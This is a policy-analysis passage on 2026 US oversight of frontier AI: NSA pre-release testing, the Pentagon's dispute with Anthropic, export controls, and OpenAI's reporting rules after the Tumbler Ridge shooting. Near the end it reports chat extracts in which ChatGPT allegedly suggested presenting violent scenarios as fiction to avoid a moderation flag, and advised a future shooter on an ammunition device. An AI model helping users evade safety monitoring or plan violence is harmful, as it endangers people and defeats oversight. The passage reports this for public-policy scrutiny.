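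However, companies may find it harder to refuse in practice than in principle. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It first offered them to a small group of partners that it had disclosed to officials. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing, but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). OpenAI released the models more widely on 9 July.

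OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models and could not be sure what would happen to its own. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls the reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems right. Some of Trump's allies disliked the new approach. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warns that restricting access to the best American models would abandon the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier.

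The government also gains influence by jointly choosing the partners that get early access. A chosen bank or software maker can repair its products before its competitors can, so a place on the list is valuable. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use such powers against companies that had any conflict with the administration. Section 3 describes the choice as a collaboration but has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two sides.

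### NSPM-11 and the NSA as a customer

Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June. The executive order deals with models before their release, while the memorandum tells defence and intelligence agencies how to buy and use AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, agencies must adopt the best models quickly, build closer partnerships with industry, and use several suppliers to avoid depending too much on one.

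For a developer that wants government business, the memorandum is stricter than the order. Under the order, a company may decline the pre-release review without penalty. But it can lose its contracts if it repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, such as the ban on switching off military systems without approval. Using several suppliers makes that threat more credible, because an agency can more easily manage without any one of them. It also protects the government if a supplier fails or has a security breach.

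The memorandum helps explain why the NSA wants frontier models for more than testing. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also hopes to acquire and use the technology faster. The agency could connect to a company-hosted service, run a model on government computers, or use one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba said humans would double-check and triple-check the results to make sure the agency obeyed the law.

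His remarks raise the question of whether the NSA may use a model for intelligence work if a developer supplied it only for testing. Section 3 makes the government's access subject to requirements on use as well as confidentiality, so the framework should contain an answer, but the White House has not published the framework.

### The August framework

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed the document with a larger group of companies. The group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

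Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said that the White House did not plan to release the framework publicly. The order classifies the benchmark and, according to Axios, the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said that unclassified information was not necessarily something "to broadcast" to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

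Outsiders therefore do not know which conditions protect a developer's secrets, who qualifies as a trusted partner, or whether allied governments can qualify. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Whether allies qualify matters to UK AISI, which had been testing some American models before public release and might now have to wait behind the US government.

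The exclusion of models with openly published weights is one part of the framework that did become known. The White House told leading developers about it in August, according to ExecutiveGov. Participants had discussed such models at the 4 August meeting, which Nvidia staff attended. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing suggests that Huang may have obtained the exclusion, but does not show that he did.

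The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that the government should examine systems that can act. It reasons that a model in a download library does nothing by itself, while an agent with passwords, tools and access to live networks can do harm. This is a good reason to test complete systems, but not to leave out open models, since anyone who downloads one can give it tools and passwords. Early testing is arguably more valuable for open models, because nobody can correct every copy after release.

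Developers have disclosed little about their participation. On 4 June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all agreed to the 30-day examinations, but the framework had not yet been written (Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026)). Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but this was also before the framework was finished.

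The best evidence comes from OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* relays an Axios report in which Altman confirms that the administration reviewed the company's Astra model before its expected release. He called the process productive and said it was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its critical level of cyber capability, so it would be surprising if it fell below the government's threshold. Yet neither the NSA nor any developer seems to have announced that Astra or any other model is a covered frontier model. Kosiba would not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the arrangement was fully running.

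### Should the NSA or CAISI do the testing?

The NSA's staff know how skilled attackers work and which flaws hostile states already use, so they can judge whether a model has found a new attack or repeated a known one. The agency also has secure facilities where it can run a dangerous model with its safeguards removed. If its tests are secret, developers cannot train a model on the answers, even by accident, so a good score is more likely to reflect skill than memory.

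The NSA's findings may also be harder for the rest of the government to ignore than CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but notes that no agency or company is legally obliged to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's June restrictions took the model offline, but the test results apparently had little influence on the decision to restrict it.

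On the other side, CAISI was already testing the main developers' models. As a civilian body, it can publish its findings without first removing intelligence secrets, and it has no use for an unrepaired software flaw. If NSA testers discovered Heron's attack on the waterworks device, their agency might want to use the same attack abroad. The order's Treasury clearinghouse exists to coordinate repairs, but Section 3 does not require the NSA to report the flaws its tests reveal. Guariglia's worry about secret stockpiles therefore applies to this process.

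In June, Dean Ball, who was then joining OpenAI, expressed concern that both testing and access to the best models could gradually move into classified government channels, with consequences for civil liberties (24/7 Wall St., *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, 2026). He was somewhat reassured because the NSA had reportedly respected Anthropic's limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

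CAISI's advantage in openness soon shrank. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. The pause was either short or partial, since CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. It still shows that a civilian tester's openness depends on the White House allowing it to publish.

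#### OpenAI's proposal and the replies

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", but OpenAI's plan gives the main role to CAISI. Under the plan, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly. The security agencies would lend it people and data, and it would have access to classified computers. This would give CAISI much of what the NSA has, but not its experience of attacking real networks.

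Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, also wanted clearer criteria for the threshold. In SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), he asks at what point a model reaches it. A company that learns only in the final weeks before a release that its model is covered may have to choose between delaying the launch and refusing the government.

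OpenAI's plan is stricter than the order in some ways, because it would make testing compulsory and the results public. It would also benefit OpenAI, because federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks and the company would keep the final decision about each of its releases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary on the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares it with a rival framework under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a CAISI report that a model could shut down hospitals would embarrass the developer, but the developer could still sell the model.

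The deadline rule is another weakness, because Congress or the White House could undermine the scheme by underfunding CAISI. The rule does protect companies from endless delay, which is a fair concern with an office this small. A better rule might give CAISI one short extension when its early results show a serious danger.

Other critics would divide the work among several bodies. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that governments will treat frontier AI as a security matter, but wants them to share power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already divided the testing between CAISI's predecessor and the NSA. The agencies can apparently still work together, since the NSA and CISA helped CAISI write its guidance on incidents during training and testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST,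 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

Returning to that division seems the best way to settle the dispute. CAISI would lead, cover biological and other dangers as well as hacking, and publish a summary for each model after its release. The NSA would run only the cyber tests that need secret knowledge, and would have to pass any flaw it found to the clearinghouse unless officials outside the agency approved an exception.

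### What a classified threshold does to accountability

The NSA's threshold is secret, unlike those in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act, so outsiders cannot contest it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order and the June restrictions move the question of who may use these models out of open politics.

The case for secrecy is strong for the test tasks but weaker for the threshold. Because the review is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid it can decline, so it has little reason to make its model underperform to stay below a published threshold, as officials might fear. The government could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help, and keep the tasks secret. UK AISI already publishes how far models get through its simulated attacks.

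Suppose criminals use Heron in May 2027 to shut down a group of hospitals. The public would want to know whether the NSA had tested the model, what it found and whether anybody warned the hospitals. The developer may have promised not to disclose the results, and the order requires no public report. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that a hidden framework does not help people work out, after a failure, whether somebody misused the model or it had a problem nobody could have foreseen.

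Courts are unlikely to review the NSA's decisions under the order, even when those decisions affect who gets a model and when. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A designation also imposes no formal duty, so a developer would struggle to show a judge that it had suffered a legal injury. The order's voluntary form reassures the industry, but it also makes the NSA's decisions harder to challenge.

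Congress has more options. Its intelligence committees can question the NSA in closed sessions, though they usually cannot tell the public what they learn. Ogles welcomed the order and promised that his subcommittee would watch how CISA carried out its part. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration urging federal safety standards and more rigorous testing, including tests of whether models can escape a closed test environment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they want the standards and independent tests to be mandatory. Congress could impose that requirement by statute, which the letter cannot do.

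The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that need no new regulator. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations, and security-cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and do not rely on AI developers for funding. But they depend on government sponsors and already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the Pentagon.

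The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests a model. In the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, but a small hospital cannot prepare an application until it knows the criteria.

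## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export restriction on a frontier model

A developer can decline the NSA's review of a new model, but the US government can use existing laws to act without the developer's consent. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens the security of government systems, and restricted the use of its products in defence work. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two of the company's models.

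### What Anthropic allowed and refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with fewer restrictions than the public one.

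Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use.

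Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, describes much wider limits. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter. In the negotiations, the two sides disagreed about only two uses.

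The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department under the new title secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

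Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban in his emails to Michael. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's view on weapons deserves some deference because it knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, but it has no comparable expertise in surveillance law.

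The bans were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new model before approving it for use.

### The deadline and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too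 dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government could not do without it.

Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and other heavy users to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On its face, his ban applied even to an aircraft maker that used Claude only to answer emails from its airline customers.

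The government's central purchasing agency complied that day by suspending Anthropic's models, and the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies followed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, also issued stop-work orders.

After the announcements, Hegseth signed two formal letters dated 3 March, each under a different statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

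On the morning of 4 March, just after the Pentagon had told Congress that Anthropic was a danger to national security, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Either he did not believe the Pentagon's finding or he thought a contract clause would remove the danger.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Under Hegseth's January instruction, any developer signing a new Pentagon contract must accept any lawful use. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

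OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". If this was a technical filter, it could have stopped a model from doing some things that the contract allowed. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion isn't strong evidence, but he was right to focus on the layer, because a filter protects the public much less if the Pentagon can switch it off.

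Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's rivals, supported its lawsuit in their personal capacities, as the list of lawyers in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows. The list also includes one outside brief for the Pentagon and 15 for Anthropic, including one from retired senior officers.

### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each statute had its own route to a judge.

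| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
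| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Designation in force in late November 2026 | No | Yes |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first, on 26 March, and temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

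On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had defeated one designation, but the other still kept Claude out of defence work.

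#### The August ruling against the Pentagon

Lin gave her main ruling on 27 August. The government's written reasons were a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after the social media posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government abandoned most of this argument in court, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military is running it.

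What remained was the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Michael's memorandum gave several reasons for this:

- Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for a part in approving operations.
- It had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

Lin found that the complaint about the press was the main reason, and that the government had therefore punished speech protected by the First Amendment. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. She was not persuaded, because Anthropic had imposed the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its work, and the idea of a supply-chain risk came up only after the dispute became public.

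Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the 2010 law. That law deals with adversaries, requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and does not let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. The government did not explain in its papers which less intrusive measures Hegseth had considered. An obvious one was to end the contract, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do that and choose another supplier.

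Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to military uncertainty, since a commander may not know whether a vital system will work if its supplier claims control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to avoid relying on such a supplier, but it does not explain why an aircraft maker could not use Claude for email.

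#### The September ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Much of it concerned the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile interference, such as hidden malicious code. Katsas held that the company manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports.

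The court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms.

Lin had considered both incidents much less serious. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the military operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael's evidence was that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use. Before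 the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out another weakness. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, so the court relied on the company's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. But the Pentagon can test an update before installing it, or keep the old version.

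The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term he considered essential. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Pentagon had not followed the law's procedures for warning a company in advance, but the judges found that the error did not affect the outcome. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law required malicious intent, as the 2010 law does.

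The two courts could reach different results because the statutes are different. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Michael's memorandum partly supports both, since he complains in it about the contract terms and about the press. Lin's account fits the announcements of 27 February better, because Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology and extended the ban far beyond military systems. The majority's account is more plausible for the narrower exclusion it upheld, which covers only Pentagon work.

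Katsas's reading of "manipulate" could affect every major developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A future secretary could designate OpenAI or Google on similar grounds. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may turn a law about hostile or compromised suppliers into one that also applies to American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A single refusal by a chatbot might give the secretary the reasonable basis that a designation still requires.

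#### The position in late 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That position is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any AI supplier.

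The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant a rehearing. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that a reversal is possible, but three is a small number to base a forecast on.

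Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. For example, a company that writes radar software for the Air Force and accounting software for a bank must stop using Claude on the radar software if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. It can keep using Claude for the bank, which Hegseth's announcement in February would have prohibited. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again because Lin permanently blocked the government-wide ban.

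The government has acted as though Anthropic were safe enough to work with. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, news reports said the NSA had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. An agency may sensibly trust a supplier for one job and not for another. But Michael's memorandum suggested that Anthropic might corrupt its own models, and that risk would be a strong reason not to install one at the NSA.

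### Who decides how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. A private company that can veto a lawful operation shares in military command without being accountable to the public for the result. Katsas similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

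This argument is weaker where the law has gaps. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys the phone location records of millions of Americans from data brokers. It then asks Claude to name everyone who attended a protest outside a military base and to list their friends, employers and political opinions. Congress has not passed the bill that would require a warrant for such purchases, so the government's lawyers might well approve the request. But Congress never decided that the military should be able to do this.

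The Pentagon can answer that Congress should close the legal gap. That could take years, and the public might never learn what the office was doing. In the meantime, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to mass surveillance. It is a weak one, because the office can turn to a developer with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic could drop its own restriction for commercial reasons. Still, a company that declines to help with mass surveillance does not deprive voters of anything they had chosen to have.

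Anthropic's position is hardest to defend in combat, for example when dozens of fast boats and armed drones attack a warship at once and the crew cannot approve each shot in time. Claude could choose the targets and fire, but the contract forbids it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If he described the meeting accurately, the proposal was unworkable, because a captain cannot call a software company in the middle of an attack.

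Anthropic's best reply is that Claude might sink a fishing boat by mistake. Some ships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, but engineers built them for that one task, whereas a language model can fail in unexpected ways. But reliability can improve. If the navy's tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than a tired crew, Anthropic would need a moral argument against autonomous weapons. A government could reasonably refuse to let a supplier's moral view decide whether a ship survives.

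Anthropic therefore has a better case for its surveillance limit than for a permanent limit on weapons. Its warning about weapons was sensible in the short term, since it came from the people who had tested the model and the Pentagon offered no test results to contradict it. A contract could allow autonomous use only after a model passes agreed trials, and then leave the decision to the military.

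Neither principle required the government to punish Anthropic. Hegseth said he had other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to one of them. The Pentagon could have let the contract end. By going further, it showed other developers what might happen to them if they refused. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Trade associations told the court that their members were afraid of similar treatment.

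Anthropic survived the supply-chain risk designation comfortably. It went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, although Michael repeated the next day that it was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. A small developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in within a week. The designation therefore puts more pressure on small companies than on the large ones whose models worry the government most.

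### The export restriction of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The voluntary testing framework under Trump's executive order was not yet ready, so the government could not use it to negotiate a delay. The restrictions took an Anthropic model offline, which probably explains why customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days.

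Export controls are hard to apply to AI models used online. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. But when a customer in Paris uses an American model, the model's weights usually stay on the developer's computers, and only the answers cross the border. The department has generally not treated using software remotely as exporting it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to cover remote access to sensitive technology, but it did not become law.

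The department has other ways to restrict a model. It can require a developer to get a licence before copying the model's weights to a data centre abroad. Biden's administration introduced such a requirement in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, and Trump's administration abandoned it that May. A model's answers may also need a licence if they contain controlled technical information, such as instructions for making certain weapons parts. The regulations also forbid Americans to support some foreign weapons and military intelligence work without a licence, even if they export nothing.

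The department can restrict a particular export without first writing a general rule, by sending the company a letter stating that the export now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's most powerful chips in 2022. The letter can take effect the day it arrives, in which case the developer has no time to comment and its competitors may not know whether the same restriction will apply to them.

Restricting foreigners' access to a model can also cut off Americans. A developer can block internet addresses outside the United States, but users abroad can easily disguise their address. If the restriction also covers foreign citizens inside the country, the developer has to check the nationality of its customers and perhaps of its own engineers. Deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Because of that risk, company lawyers might advise switching the model off for everyone until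 the company can tell which users the restriction covers.

There is a clear case for such a restriction. If a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, a foreign intelligence service can get much of the benefit of stealing it by renting access. A voluntary review cannot prevent this when the developer wants to sell access. At least in theory, export controls also leave most decisions about the American market to the developer.

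But foreign customers include banks and hospitals in allied countries, which need the same model to find flaws in their own systems. If they lose access without warning, they have reason to turn to a supplier that Washington cannot cut off, such as the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. An exemption for close allies would reduce this risk, and the Commerce Department already has such exemptions for many other products.

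The restriction was also hard to reconcile with Trump's promise, ten days earlier, not to use Section 3 of his order to require licences for new models, because an export licence requirement can have nearly the same effect on a company that sells worldwide.

An export restriction would also be harder for a developer to challenge than a supply-chain designation. Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from that act. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, for example by punishing its speech, but it cannot ask a judge to overturn a restriction under the act merely because the department's reasons were poor.

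## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and when developers report users to police

While the Pentagon and the Commerce Department used their powers to restrict a developer, police more often need a developer's help, because a company may be the first to learn that a user is planning violence. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia after its staff debated whether to tell the police. The company did not tell them, and on 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. Canadian law left OpenAI free to decide whether to make a law-enforcement referral, meaning a report of a user to the police.

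### From the first flag to the shooting

An automated review flagged messages in which Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The messages alarmed some of the OpenAI employees who read them. The company discussed whether to alert the Canadian police but decided against it, and banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

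Van Rootselaar was 18 when she carried out the attack. She killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and her mother and half-brother at a nearby house. She wounded 27 other people and then shot herself.

The next day, OpenAI staff met a representative of the provincial government to discuss opening the company's first Canadian office, a meeting they had arranged weeks earlier. Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that, according to the province, the staff did not mention that OpenAI might have evidence about the shooting. On 12 February the company asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the attack. OpenAI had a procedure for referring dangerous users to the police, but apparently did not know whom to contact in British Columbia.

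OpenAI later discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. In September the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from her conversations, which Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* summarises. On the first account, she had discussed an attack on a famous shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT described what a shotgun could do in a crowded classroom and suggested presenting violent scenarios as fiction to avoid another flag. In November the magazine reported that ChatGPT had also praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it (CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026)).

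Others should soon be able to check these extracts. OpenAI tried for months to keep the conversations confidential, but a US judge ordered their release on 8 December with limited redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

Van Rootselaar's second account shows the weakness of banning a user without telling the police. She could keep using ChatGPT, and OpenAI no longer connected her new messages with the ones that had worried its staff.

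### An imminent and credible risk

OpenAI uses software to look for users who seem to be planning to harm others. The software passes their conversations to a small team of people trained on the company's usage policies. If the team finds "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI reports the user to the police. If the team finds only a breach of the rules, OpenAI can ban the user without telling anyone.

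A man who writes that he has a gun and will shoot his former manager tomorrow meets every part of this test, but a teenager who describes school shootings for a week without giving a date may not, even if she means it. OpenAI concluded in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar's messages did not meet the test, and since the attack was eight months away, the danger was arguably not imminent. But police can do much more with eight months than with one day, including talking to the family, checking for firearms and involving a doctor. Requiring imminence therefore excludes many of the cases in which a warning would be most useful.

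On 26 February 2026 OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had already changed how it applied the test. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure over Tumbler*, company vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote in a letter that mental health and behavioural specialists now helped with difficult cases. Reviewers also made more allowance for the possibility that a user planning an attack might not discuss its target, means or timing. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's first account to police under the new criteria.

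The words "imminent and credible" remain, so the change is in how reviewers interpret them. If Mother Jones is right that the user discussed a particular mall on the first account, the lack of a target did not stop the referral in 2025, though the lack of a date may have.

Every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police, as Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, points out in the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Google has long said that it may give a government agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta has said that it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither policy mentions imminence, so both companies could report a user whom OpenAI's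 2025 test would have excluded. Both companies wrote these policies for services such as email and social media, and neither policy requires the company to act.

### What Canada's governments did

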